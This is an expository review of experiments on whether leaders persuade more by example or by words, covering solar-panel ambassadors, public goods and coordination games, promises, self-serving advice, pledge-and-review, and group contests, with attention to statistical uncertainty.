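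In the draft, towns whose ambassador installed panels had about 19 more installations than other towns. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for earlier installations, the number of suitable homes, the ambassador's gender and official position, and whether the ambassador already had panels. But the ambassadors who bought panels may have been more enthusiastic, which none of these controls directly measures, or better at persuading people. A good local installation company could also have attracted both the ambassador and the neighbors.

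To deal with that problem, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used whether the ambassadors' roofs were suitable for panels. Ambassadors could take part only if they were. Suitability depended on things like shade, not enthusiasm, so ambassadors with suitable roofs should have been about as enthusiastic at the start as those with unsuitable ones.

Having a suitable home raised an ambassador's chance of installing panels by 60 percentage points. The estimates imply that towns whose ambassador had a suitable home gained about 16 more installations than the others. If the home's suitability affected the town's installations only by letting the ambassador install panels, dividing 16 by 0.6 gives the effect of an ambassador installing them, about 27 extra installations per town.

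If zeal had explained the original difference, this second estimate should have been much smaller than 19. It was larger, although both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 4 to 34 for the first and 10 to 45 for the second.

The method deals well with the possibility that some ambassadors were more enthusiastic from the start. It can't separate the effect of the deed itself from the effect of any enthusiasm or knowledge ambassadors gained by installing panels. An ambassador who has installed them can answer questions about paperwork and costs, and may talk about solar power more often. The method also fails if ambassadors with shaded roofs lost interest in promoting something they could not have themselves.

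Survey experiments remove most of these differences by giving everyone the same words. In the first, 200 people recruited online read a description of the program and an ambassador's appeal to join it. Kraft-Todd and colleagues randomly told them either that the ambassador had installed panels or that he had chosen not to. Readers then rated their own likelihood of installing panels on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 among those told he had installed them and 3.97 among those told he had not.

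The appeal was identical, so the ambassador's eloquence could not explain the difference. But readers only stated an intention and did not have to buy anything. No version left out the ambassador's own decision, so some of the difference may come from the harm done by an ambassador who rejects his own advice rather than the benefit of one who follows it.

Another experiment, with 1,206 people, tested appeals to wear a mask when sick, replace a lawn with more sustainable plants, buy carbon offsets for flights or buy only used goods. Readers were again more willing to do these things when the person making the appeal did them too. The effect was less than half as large as the effect for solar panels in the first experiment.

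The remaining experiment tested whether a deed still matters when people know what the ambassador believes. The 399 participants read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador, talking in confidence, either praise solar panels or express doubts about them. The average rating was 5.20 after praise and 2.40 after doubts. Whether the ambassador had installed panels made a difference of only 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 in the first experiment.

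So a deed adds much less once people trust what they have heard. People believe a private remark they overhear much more than a public statement, but real leaders can't easily arrange to be overheard, and a leader known for doing so would soon lose the added credibility.

Buying solar panels may pay off for the household, and neighbors who are unsure about this can learn from what the ambassador does. But in a standard public goods game, everyone already knows the return, so a leader's contribution can only show that the leader is willing to give.

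### How much a contradiction hurts

The experiment with the overheard remark suggests that an ambassador's sincerity matters more than whether he follows his own advice. Readers rated their likelihood of installing panels at 4.89 when the ambassador had not installed them but privately praised them, and at 2.46 when he had installed them but privately doubted their benefits. People often dislike hypocrites, which might still help explain why ambassadors without panels recruited fewer neighbors.

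Ratings were still somewhat lower when the ambassador's deeds contradicted his words. Among readers who overheard praise, the averages imply a rating of about 5.5 if the ambassador had installed panels, roughly 0.6 higher than if he had not.

*From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (2018) models how people react when leaders say one thing and do another. In this model, too, the damage varies. People's reactions depend on how large a gap they see between the words and the deeds and on how they interpret it, and the consequences are sometimes positive.

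One likely reason is the direction of the gap between words and deeds. A leader who gives more than promised has said something false, as has one who gives less, but followers have little reason to resent the extra giving. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, receivers cooperated 17% of the time with senders who had promised to cooperate and then defected. They cooperated 52% of the time with senders who had said they would defect and then cooperated, though there were only 21 such cases.

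In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, recommendations acted as an upper limit on contributions, so a leader who plans to give 25 tokens should not recommend 15 in the hope of pleasantly surprising everyone.

Workplace research also links leaders' consistency with followers' trust. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, a meta-analysis, examines "behavioral integrity," the match between what leaders say and do. Behavioral integrity was more strongly related to followers' trust and job performance than leaders' moral integrity was. But employees who already trust a manager may overlook broken promises and rate the manager as consistent, so the relationship may exist partly because trust makes managers seem consistent.

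## When leaders do not keep their word

A leader's credibility is how far followers expect the leader's messages to be true or acted on. A leader can damage it by stating something false about the project, announcing a contribution and not making it, or giving advice that helps the leader at the followers' expense. Leaders in Berlin went back on 63 of their 160 announcements, but they could not mislead anyone about the project because everyone knew the payoffs.

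### Why some lies tempt more than others

A leader can exaggerate a project's return only if followers do not know it. The temptation is then strong, because followers may give nothing if they learn that the project is mediocre. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, created this temptation for three players at once. Each had a private clue about whether the return was high or low and could send the others a message. The group did best if everyone reported honestly, but each player gained if the others thought the return was high. Messages were mostly truthful, though less so when exaggerating paid more.

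Leaders can make an announcement about their own contribution come true, but they cannot make a poor project excellent after calling it excellent. A leader who has announced 25 tokens can avoid lying by contributing them, at a net cost of 15 tokens when each token returns 0.4 to the leader.

Self-serving advice is the hardest to expose, because advice such as "You should invest" contains no claim that followers can check, and the adviser can blame bad luck if it turns out badly. But advisers are tempted to mislead followers only when their interests differ.

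Repeated interaction can discourage leaders from breaking their word or giving dishonest advice if followers find out what happened and the leader still needs them. Followers who can see the leader's contribution can tell whether it matched the announcement, but not whether bad advice was dishonest or mistaken. Leaders may also respond by lying more carefully. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) studied a repeated game in which some players had private information, and found that people with a reputation to protect replaced lies that others could detect with lies they could deny.

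### Talking about the project or about oneself

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013), in *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, compared false statements about a project with announcements that leaders did not keep, using the same game. A leader and a follower each decided whether to contribute 40 points. The project's return was equally likely to be low, middle or high, and only the leader knew which. The table shows what a player earned.

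| Return | Neither contributes | Only this player contributes | Only the other contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Middle | 40 | 30 | 100 | 90 |
| High | 40 | 60 | 160 | 180 |

Nobody gains from a contribution at the low return, and even a selfish player should contribute at the high return. Only the middle return creates the usual conflict between self-interest and joint interest, because a player who contributes loses 10 points and the other player gains 60.

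A selfish follower who knows nothing about the return should keep the 40 points, since contributing them would bring back only 30 on average. If the follower can rule out the low return, the average rises to 45 and contributing is the better choice. A selfish leader therefore wants to send the same encouraging message whether the return is middle or high.

At the middle return, honesty lowers a leader's earnings much more when the leader talks about the return than when the leader talks about contributing. A leader who admits that the return is middling can expect a selfish follower to keep the points, which leaves the leader with 40 instead of 100. A leader who says "I contribute" can make the statement true by contributing and still earn 90.

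Participants at Tilburg University played 21 rounds with randomly assigned roles and a new partner each round, so leaders had almost no personal reputation to protect. In two versions, the leader had to send a message about either the return or the leader's contribution. In the other versions, the follower either saw the leader's actual contribution or learned nothing. The next table covers the last 11 rounds, when players had some experience. Its last column shows how followers responded when they heard that the return was high, heard "I contribute" or saw a contribution.

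| What the follower learned | Leaders who contributed at the middle return | Followers who contributed after an encouraging signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 39% (no signal) |
| Message about the return | 14% | 61% |
| Message about the leader's contribution | 33% | 53% |
| The leader's actual contribution | 81% | 88% |

At the middle return, leaders who talked about the return contributed nothing 86% of the time, compared with 67% for leaders who talked about their own contribution (p = 0.03). They also told the truth less often (21% compared with 41%), although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.06).

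The 41% figure overstates how reliable promises to contribute were, because nearly half of the truthful messages came from leaders who said they would give nothing. At the middle return, leaders said "I contribute" in 73% of cases, and the reported percentages imply that they kept their word in only about a third of those.

#### Is a promise harder to break?

Leaders may have lied less about their contributions because being honest meant giving up 10 points rather than 60. Or they may have seen "I contribute" as a promise and felt worse about breaking it than about misstating a fact.

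To separate these explanations, Serra-Garcia and colleagues ran another version in which leaders chose first and then reported "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed." A leader could still avoid lying by giving up 10 points, but the message described a past action and no longer resembled a promise. Contributions at the middle return fell to 18%, close to the 14% among leaders who talked about the return. Yet in 88% of cases leaders said they had contributed.

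Serra-Garcia and colleagues conclude that people feel more bound by a promise than by a report. The result fits that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 33% and 18% has a p-value of 0.06 on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The number of available messages may also have mattered. Leaders had three messages about the return but only two about their contribution. When the researchers reduced the messages about the return to two, contributions were 23%, which is not significantly different from 14% but also not far from 33%.

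#### What followers made of the messages

Followers had nearly as much reason to contribute after an encouraging message as after a visible contribution. The return had a 6% to 7% chance of being low after a message and a 2% chance after a contribution. In all three cases, a follower earned 2 to 4 points more on average by contributing. But followers contributed much less often after messages, so they must have cared about more than the return. They may have disliked the idea of being deceived, or of ending up with less than a leader who gave nothing.

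There is some evidence that broken announcements bothered followers more than false statements of fact. When leaders talked about their own contributions, followers who had already heard a lie were less likely to contribute. Serra-Garcia and colleagues found no similar effect when leaders talked about the return.

Leaders gained little from being able to lie. They earned 90 points per round when followers could see their contribution and 73 when they could only announce one (p = 0.03). The 73 points were about what they earned when they could not communicate at all. Players together earned 89% of the possible total when the leader's contribution was visible. They earned 75% to 76% with messages, which was not significantly more than the 73% they earned without any.

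### Advice that pays the adviser

Leaders in the Tilburg experiment faced a new follower every round. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, an adviser led the same five investors for 20 rounds and could lose their trust.

Each investor had 7 units of experimental money and either kept them or invested them. Those who invested each earned the number of people who invested plus the project's quality, a random number from 0 to 5. If all five invested, each earned 5 plus the quality, so investing was profitable at a quality of 3 or more, broke even at 2 and lost money below that. Anyone who invested alone always lost money.

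The adviser wanted investment more often than the investors did. The adviser earned 10 units if all five invested when quality was above 0, or if nobody invested when quality was 0, and 2 units otherwise. Everyone's interests therefore agreed when quality was 0 or at least 3. At a quality of 1, full investment gave the adviser 8 extra units but left each investor 1 unit worse off.

In the basic version, only the adviser received an estimate of the project's quality that was right 80% of the time. The adviser then sent all five investors the same message, "invest" or "don't invest." After each round, investors learned the true quality and how many had invested, but not the estimate, so when an adviser recommended a bad project, they could not tell whether the adviser had lied or received a wrong estimate.

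This game differs from a standard public goods game because a selfish investor should invest if the project is good and the others will invest too. It still shows what leaders do when they are tempted to give bad advice but will need the same followers again.

#### When restraint pays

A simplified calculation shows how repetition can keep an adviser honest. Suppose the estimate is always right, and the adviser recommends investing only at a quality of 2 or more. If investors always follow, the adviser earns 10 in five of the six possible cases and 2 in the other, an average of 8.67 per round. If investors never invest, whatever the adviser says, the average is 3.33. Each round of refusal lowers the adviser's average earnings by 5.33. The adviser gains 8 by recommending a project of quality 1, so it takes two rounds of refusal, a loss of 10.67, to deter this. The threat disappears in the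 last round, because investors have no later rounds in which to refuse.

Most advisers showed some restraint. Cooper and colleagues looked for the lowest estimate at which each of 84 advisers recommended investing. Twelve followed the rule that would have served them best in a single round, recommending investment at any estimate above 0. Another 24 required an estimate of at least 2, and 20 required 3 or more. The other 28 followed no such rule consistently. Where the researchers could detect a pattern, these advisers tended to start with self-serving advice and become more cautious.

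Investors' reactions may have led the inconsistent advisers to change their advice. In the first ten rounds of advice, these advisers lost about 0.6 investors the next time they recommended investing after a bad recommendation. Advisers who stuck to self-serving advice lost only about 0.2, so they had less reason to change.

Advisers who required an estimate of 2 or more before making a recommendation earned the most, at least in groups that had rarely invested before the adviser arrived. More cautious advisers earned less because they passed up rounds in which a recommendation would have paid them and was unlikely to hurt anyone. But advisers chose their own rules, so those who chose well may have earned more for other reasons.

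Cooper and colleagues also had a computer send the self-serving advice in 16 groups. Investors followed its recommendations 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers in the basic version. People in the adviser's role earned no more when the computer sent its aggressive advice than advisers who gave their own.

The researchers attribute this to damaged credibility. But investors knew that the adviser could not control the messages, and they did not know what rule produced them. They may instead have distrusted the computer, much as players ignored a computer's suggestions in the experiment by Levy and colleagues.

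#### Does trust recover?

Advisers lost some of their followers after giving bad advice. Cooper and colleagues counted advice as bad if the adviser recommended investing and the quality turned out to be 0 or 1. They estimate that bad advice lowered the number of investors by about 0.7 each of the next two times the adviser recommended investing. The actual drops were probably somewhat smaller, because the statistical model does not keep the number of investors between 0 and 5.

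By the third recommendation, the estimated loss had shrunk to about 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Trust seems to have been returning, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it had fully recovered.

The effect of a bad record lasted longer when people could see the whole record. After the 20 rounds, each adviser moved to a new group, whose members saw a table of the adviser's earlier decisions and their outcomes. The next table shows how many of the five new investors, on average, invested when the adviser recommended it.

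| Bad recommendations to the previous group | Advisers | New investors who invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 4.08 |
| One | 27 | 3.83 |
| Two or more | 30 | 2.92 |

Advisers who had given bad advice before might have given more of it to the new group. To account for this, Cooper and colleagues used the number of times an adviser had, by chance, received a misleadingly high estimate. This analysis also shows that investors in the new group followed advisers less if they had given bad advice in the old one (p = 0.034). Investors therefore held honest mistakes, as well as deliberate deception, against advisers.

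More accurate estimates helped advisers more than letting investors check their honesty. When Cooper and colleagues raised the accuracy of the estimates from 80% to 90%, both advisers and investors earned significantly more, even after allowing for the immediate losses that wrong estimates caused. When investors saw the adviser's estimate after each round, neither side's earnings changed significantly. When advisers recommended investing, at least four of the five investors did so in an average of 43% of groups in the basic version, 57% when they saw the estimate afterward and 68% when the estimate was more accurate.

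An investor who ignores an adviser may still believe that the project is good. In another version, investors saw the same estimate as the adviser before they chose, so the adviser had no private information to misrepresent. On average, 4.00 investors followed a recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 in the basic version. The recommendation seems to have worked mainly by changing what each investor expected the others to do. After bad advice, an investor who does not blame the adviser might still refuse because the others seem likely to refuse.

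Some advisers could also report their estimate as a number. In the first 20 rounds of advice, 86% of these reports were true. This includes rounds in which advisers had no reason to lie, so the fairer comparison is with the average of about 65% true statements across all three returns in Tilburg, not the 21% for the middle return alone. The difference is consistent with repetition making leaders more honest, but the games differed in other ways, and advisers in this one could choose not to report a number.

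### When every member makes an announcement

In two other experiments, one by Rick Wilson and Jane Sell and the other by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, every group member makes announcements. These experiments bear on leadership only indirectly, because nobody's message has special standing and each person must judge several announcements at once. But they test whether announcements become more useful when people know what others did in the past or can judge one another.

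#### Announcements and past behavior

Wilson and Sell (1997), in *Liar, Liar*, studied a repeated public goods game that varied whether groups had announcements, information about members' past behavior, or both. They report that combining announcements with more information about the past lowered contributions. They had expected the information to help cooperation by letting people build reputations and recognize liars. They attribute the result to distrust, which developed quickly.

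Later papers give conflicting accounts of the experiment. Duffy and Feltovich write that groups with both kinds of information did about as well as groups with neither. Bochet and Putterman say only that the announcements failed to produce cooperation. *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments* (Berlemann, Dittrich and Markwardt, 2004) cites Wilson and Sell as finding that announcements increased cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

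The lack of feedback in the comparison groups may explain part of the poor result. People who never learn that others are free riding have less reason to stop giving. Contributions in the informed groups could therefore have been lower because members saw how little others gave, whether or not anyone had lied. Participants could also send only one announcement before each decision, so they could not adjust their plans to one another.

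Berlemann and colleagues got a more hopeful result in a classroom experiment in Dresden with 12 groups of five. Announcements had almost no effect when members learned only the group's totals. The researchers report that when members could see each person's announcement and contribution after each round, contributions rose significantly and fell less far short of what people had announced.

But the gain was small. Judging from average earnings, people gave about 4.3 of their 10 tokens without announcements, 4.2 when they saw only totals and 4.8 when they saw individual records. With four groups in each version, a difference of half a token could easily be due to chance.

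#### Pledge and review

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries set their own targets for cutting emissions and then review one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a similar process with 195 students in Magdeburg.

Each member of a five-person group had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed, black or red, paid each member €0.05. A disaster could also cost every member €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Above 50, the risk fell steadily and reached zero if the group contributed all 100.

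The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving expensive red ones. After the first 50 chips, each further chip lowered the risk by two percentage points, worth €0.40 to each member on average. A red chip then returned €0.45 to its giver, similar to a return of 0.4 or 0.5 in the standard game. Below 50, it returned only €0.05, so a member who expected the others to give little had especially little reason to give red chips.

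Each member first proposed a group target, and the middle proposal became the target. Members then pledged a number of chips each and contributed in two stages, with everyone's choices visible after each stage. The target and the pledges were not binding.

In three of the four versions, members also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), as in German schools. They did this after the pledges, between the two contributions or after the second one. The grades did not affect earnings.

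Review had a clearer effect on targets and pledges than on contributions. Groups chose significantly higher targets when the review came after the pledges or at the end. The evidence that pledges rose was weaker, with p-values below 0.10 in all three versions of the review. Contributions did not rise significantly in any version.

Contributions increased most with the review at the end, when groups gave 19% more than groups without a review (p = 0.112). The average risk of disaster was 62% with this review and 84% without one, which would be a useful reduction if the effect is real. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment can't rule out an effect of that size. Since this review came after all the contributions, it could have changed them only because members knew that grades were coming.

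Groups that pledged more tended to give more, but high pledges did not guarantee high giving. The next table combines all four versions and sorts the groups by how much they finally gave.

| Total contribution | Groups | Average target | Average total pledge | Free riders per group in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 chips or more | 11 | 94 | 91 | 0.09 |
| 51 to 74 chips | 22 | 91 | 85 | 0.41 |
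| 50 chips or fewer | 6 | 85 | 75 | 1.66 |

The six least successful groups pledged an average of 75 chips, enough to halve the risk of disaster, but then gave too few to reduce it at all. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage as a free rider. They think that free riders hurt their groups by example as well as by withholding their own chips, because conditional cooperators gave less in the second stage after seeing others free ride.

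Members graded pledges differently once they could check them against contributions. When they had seen only pledges, each extra chip pledged improved a person's grade by about a third of a point. In the review between the two contributions, pledges had no clear effect on grades, and members graded one another on what they had given. At the end, each extra chip pledged made the grade 0.16 points worse if contributions were the same, while each extra chip contributed improved it by 0.31 to 0.34 points.

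## How the comparison changes in coordination games and group contests

Leaders in the American experiment clearly raised contributions only in the weakest-link game. This is a coordination game, so a leader who persuades the others to cooperate has a selfish reason to cooperate too. Contests between groups change the comparison in a different way, because the more members contribute to their group, the more they may harm everyone outside it.

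### When a message sustains itself

The simplest coordination game is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The table shows one player's earnings in the version from *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) and in an altered version made up for comparison.

| | Stag hunt | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70 | 70 |
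| Only this player cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 55 | 60 |
| Neither cooperates | 55 | 40 |

In both versions, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is at least 75% likely to cooperate too. Two players who would both prefer to cooperate may therefore fail to do so because neither is confident enough that the other will.

Suppose one player announces, "I will cooperate," and the partner believes it and cooperates. In the stag hunt, the speaker earns 70 by keeping the promise and 55 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. In the standard public goods game, a leader earns more by breaking a promise that the followers believe.

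The announcement is also self-signaling in the stag hunt, since a player who plans to defect earns 55 whatever the partner does and has no reason to lie. But in the altered version, a player who plans to defect earns 60 if the partner cooperates and 40 otherwise, so players would announce cooperation whether or not they planned to cooperate.

The game theorist Robert Aumann based an objection on this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). If players want their partners to cooperate regardless of what they plan to do themselves, an announcement reveals only what the speaker wants the partner to do. The partner already knew that, so the announcement should change nothing.

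Joseph Farrell found this argument compelling when players decide what to do before they speak, but less clear when they speak first. A player who is still undecided can announce cooperation, expect the partner to believe it, and then find that cooperating pays best. Farrell and Rabin later accepted the force of Aumann's objection but still suspected that talk would help players cooperate in such games.

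*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested the objection with 160 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Some played a game like the stag hunt above. Others played a game in which everyone wants their partner to cooperate, as in the altered version. In half the sessions, both players announced their intentions before choosing.

| | Objection does not apply | Objection applies |
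|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Only one cooperated, without announcements | 30% | 27% |
| Only one cooperated, with announcements | 13.5% | 47% |
| Players who kept a promise to cooperate | 87% | 45% |

Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but they kept the promise much less often in the game where Aumann's objection applied. Even when both players had promised, fewer than half cooperated in that game, compared with more than 96% in the other.

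These results support Aumann more than Farrell and Rabin. Announcements increased cooperation where Aumann's objection applied (p = 0.027), but that test treats people who had played one another as independent observations, and there were only two sessions of each kind. Announcements also made it much more common for one player to cooperate alone, which is the worst outcome for that player.

Leaders face a further difficulty because they usually speak alone. Clark and colleagues note that an announcement from one player was much less effective than an exchange of announcements in an earlier experiment with the same kind of game.

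### Hearing a promise or seeing a past action

The 2002 experiment by Duffy and Feltovich used the same three games as their follow-up, but no receiver saw both a message and the sender's previous action. It had 13 sessions of 20 people.

The researchers expected messages to work best in the stag hunt, where honesty is in a player's interest, and past actions to work best in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player always defects. Chicken falls between the two. Each player earns 70 if both cooperate and 40 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 80 and the cooperator earns 50. A selfish player who believes a partner's promise to cooperate therefore has a reason to defect.

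The next table, based on a draft from 2000, shows how well each signal predicted the sender's behavior and how much the players earned. Earnings are on a scale from 0 (the lowest total the two players could earn) to 100 (the highest).

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender did what the message said | 63% | 89% | 54% |
| Sender repeated the past action | 72% | 80% | 67% |
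| Earnings with no signal | 11 | 45 | 70 |
| Earnings with a message | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Earnings with a past action | 27 | 64 | 78 |

Messages predicted behavior better than past actions did in the stag hunt, and past actions predicted it better in the other two games. Earnings were also higher with messages in the stag hunt and with past actions in the other two games, though the two signals were practically tied in the prisoner's dilemma. None of these differences in earnings was significant at the 5% level. The evidence that messages are more reliable when interests align is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lead to higher earnings than past actions do.

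In the stag hunt, a message can raise the expected earnings from cooperating above those from defecting. Without any signal, a player could expect to earn 46 points by cooperating and was certain to earn 55 by defecting. Senders who promised to cooperate kept their word 92% of the time, which raised the expected earnings from cooperating to 65 points. Receivers cooperated after 98% of these promises. When receivers instead saw that the sender had cooperated in the last round, their expected earnings from cooperating were 62 points, and 83% of them cooperated.

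In the prisoner's dilemma, receivers could expect to lose about 20 points by cooperating after a promise and 17 after seeing a cooperative action. Even so, 50% cooperated after a promise and 60% after an action. Those who cooperated seem to have been rewarding cooperative partners, as conditional cooperators do in public goods games.

Past actions predict behavior partly because people have habits. When nobody could see past actions in the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 37% of the time if they had just cooperated and 16% of the time if they had just defected. A record of past actions can therefore be informative even if the sender never meant it as an example, though it doesn't commit the sender to the same action next time.

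Results in a trust game are similar to those in the prisoner's dilemma. An investor decides whether to trust an allocator, who can share the proceeds or keep them. The allocator wants the investor's trust whether or not they plan to share, so a promise to share is not self-signaling. Bracht and Feltovich found that showing investors the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, whereas a message from the allocator had little effect.

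### Suggesting an effort or making it

Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, compared words with actual deeds in a weakest-link game that makes cooperation especially risky. Each of four players chooses an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earns

200 + 6 × (lowest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort)

Each player earns 200 points if all choose 0 and 240 points if all choose 40. A player who chooses 40 while someone else chooses 0 earns nothing, so choosing 40 risks 200 points for a possible gain of 40 points.

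If the others will choose either 0 or 40, a player should choose 40 only when there is at least a five-in-six chance that all three others will. If she judges each of them separately, she must be about 94% sure of each. Once she sees the leader choose 40, she must still be about 91% sure of each of the other two. A leader's deed makes cooperation only slightly safer in this game because followers still can't be certain what the other followers will choose.

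Dong and colleagues expected followers to respond more to an effort they had seen than to a suggestion of the same size. They also expected leaders to suggest higher efforts than they would dare to choose when moving first, so it was unclear which kind of leadership would achieve more.

The experiment involved 252 students in Nottingham, in fixed groups of four. Some groups had a randomly chosen leader for the first ten rounds, and others got a leader only after ten rounds. Followers stated what they would do after every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. The next table covers the first ten rounds.

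| | No leader | Words | Deeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's suggestion, round 1 | – | 30.0 | – |
| Leader's effort, round 1 | – | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Followers' effort, round 1 | 20.1 (all players) | 25.2 | 19.8 |
| Groups with lowest effort above 0, round 10 | 3 of 35 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Both expectations proved right. Leaders who used words suggested higher numbers than other leaders chose, as they did in the Berlin and American experiments, but followers matched a number more closely when the leader had chosen it rather than only suggested it. The difference in matching was not significant in the first round. In later rounds, followers of leaders present from the start chose about 5 units more when the leader had chosen a number than when the leader had suggested the same number.

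Followers had some reason to doubt their leaders, who chose less effort than they had suggested in about 44% of the cases where they suggested a positive effort. After each round, followers saw everyone's efforts but not who had made them, so they could tell that somebody had ignored the suggestion but not whether it was the leader.

The higher suggestions and the stronger response to deeds roughly offset each other, and Dong and colleagues found no significant difference in group effort between the two kinds of leadership. Across both kinds, the lowest effort stayed above zero in about a third of groups with a leader, compared with fewer than a tenth of groups without one.

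Neither leading by words nor leading by deeds helped groups that had already failed. In 27 of the groups that got a leader after ten rounds, the lowest effort had fallen to zero by then. When the leader appeared, 48 of the 108 members of these groups raised their effort, but the lowest effort in all 27 groups was again zero in the final round.

The main obstacle was followers who chose zero whatever the leader did. When leaders who used words arrived after ten rounds, about 30% of followers would have chosen zero even after a suggestion of 40, and by the last round about 75% would have. Even if each follower has only a 30% chance of refusing, all three will go along only about a third of the time.

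Having a leader did not significantly raise these groups' earnings. Groups that had a leader for half the game earned an average of 191 points per round, compared with 183 in groups that never had one. Both averages are below the 200 points that any player could have guaranteed by always choosing zero, because groups lost more points in early efforts to cooperate than the successful groups gained.

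In larger groups, a leader has more followers to persuade, and a single refusal is still enough to hold everyone back. With ten players and these payoffs, a follower who hears a suggestion would need to be about 98% sure that each of the nine others will go along with it. A 2015 draft of the Nottingham paper cites an experiment by Weber and colleagues (2001) in which a leader's message after two rounds failed to produce high effort in large groups. But size isn't the only factor, because leaders helped the American weakest-link groups considerably, and those groups had six members.

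### Free-text messages under different pay

The Nottingham leaders could send only a number. In *Effective leadership across economic contexts*, Cooper, d'Adda and Weber (2024) tested free-text messages when followers did the same work under different pay rules. They did not test leading by deeds.

Each group had three workers, who counted zeros in tables of digits for eight minutes per period, and a supervisor, who led the group but did not work. Under revenue sharing, each worker earned $2 times the group's average number of completed tables. Under weak-link pay, each earned $2 times the lowest number any worker completed. Under tournament pay, the most productive worker earned $24, the second $12, and the third nothing. The supervisor always earned $2 times the average, so the supervisor's incentives were the same under all three schemes.

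Workers could quit at any time and earn $1.20 a minute for doing nothing. Under revenue sharing, a worker who worked at the average speed from the first period, before groups formed, added about $0.59 a minute to their own pay. A selfish worker should therefore quit, although the group would lose more than the worker gained. Under weak-link pay, the same work earned a worker about $1.77 a minute if the other two kept pace, so a worker who trusted them had good reason to continue.

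In some groups, the supervisor could send messages from the fourth period on. Messages raised output by about 8.4 tables per group per period under weak-link pay, but by only 0.4 under revenue sharing and 0.5 in the tournament. The weak-link gain is large, since weak-link groups without messages completed fewer than ten tables per period by the end.

The experiment had 173 groups, far more than most leadership experiments, so its small estimates are fairly informative. Under revenue sharing, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of messages runs from −3 to 4 tables. Messages may have helped a little, but probably not nearly as much as under weak-link pay. Workers had not reached their limit, since many were still quitting early.

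The messages kept people working longer but not faster. Some of the benefit may have come before any message was sent. Weak-link groups that knew their supervisor could later send messages were already producing more, perhaps because their members expected the leader to coordinate everyone's effort.

The weak result under revenue sharing contrasts with the large gains that Koukoumelis and colleagues found from free-text messages in a public goods game. This may be because the supervisors, like the leaders in the experiment by Boulu-Reshef and colleagues, profited from work they took no part in. Followers may mind this less under weak-link pay, where they need a leader mainly to assure them that the others will keep working.

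### Leaders of rival groups

In all these games, higher contributions can benefit everyone involved. In *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, Heine and Riedl (2026) studied leaders whose groups instead competed for a fixed prize, so what helped one group hurt the other.

Two groups of four played 15 rounds. Each member received 120 tokens per round and could spend any number of them on lottery tickets for their group. If one group bought 300 tickets and the other 100, the first had a 75% chance of winning. In the basic version, each member of the winning group received 480 tokens.

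The tickets determine which group gets the prize but do not make it larger. If both groups buy the same number, each has an even chance of winning, however many they buy.

| Tickets bought by each group | Average earnings per person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 360 |
| 120 (prediction for selfish players) | 330 |
| 360 (close to the actual average) | 270 |
| 480 (all their tokens) | 240 |

Within a group, however, buying tickets resembles contributing to a public good. When both groups buy 360, one more ticket costs its buyer 1 token and adds about 0.33 tokens to each member's expected earnings. The group gains 1.33 tokens in all, and the rival group loses the same amount. If each group bought the number of tickets that maximized its own total earnings, both would spend everything and end up with the lowest earnings in the table, so a leader who overcomes free riding in this game increases the waste.

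The evidence that setting an example escalates a contest is suggestive at best. Heine and Riedl conclude in their 2025 discussion paper that leaders mostly increased spending. But the increase over groups without a leader was not significant when leaders simply bought their tickets first and their own group saw how many (p = 0.144). It was somewhat clearer when leaders also divided the prize (p = 0.095). Heine and Riedl also cite an earlier contest experiment, by Loerakker and van Winden, that found no significant effect of leading by example.

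There is better evidence that followers copied their leaders. When leaders only set an example, each follower bought about 0.32 more tickets for every extra ticket the leader bought in the same round, or nearly one more ticket among the three followers. Selfish followers should have bought fewer tickets when the leader bought more.

In another version, the two leaders could chat privately for 45 seconds before each round and then set an example for their own groups. Spending fell over time and was lower than in every other version with leaders. It was also lower than in groups without leaders, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.219). The chats seem to have kept leaders from making the contest worse than one without leaders.

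Even the comparisons among versions with leaders are less certain than they look. The reported p-values are between 0.026 and 0.032, but they appear to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to just above 0.05. Each version also had only nine pairs of groups.

The chats suggest that talk may have helped by encouraging restraint. Leaders spent about 14 tokens less when they discussed low spending and about 19 more when they discussed high spending. But leaders who already planned to spend little may have been more likely to propose it, so this doesn't prove that talking about low spending reduced it. Oddly, spending was higher when the chats included friendly small talk.

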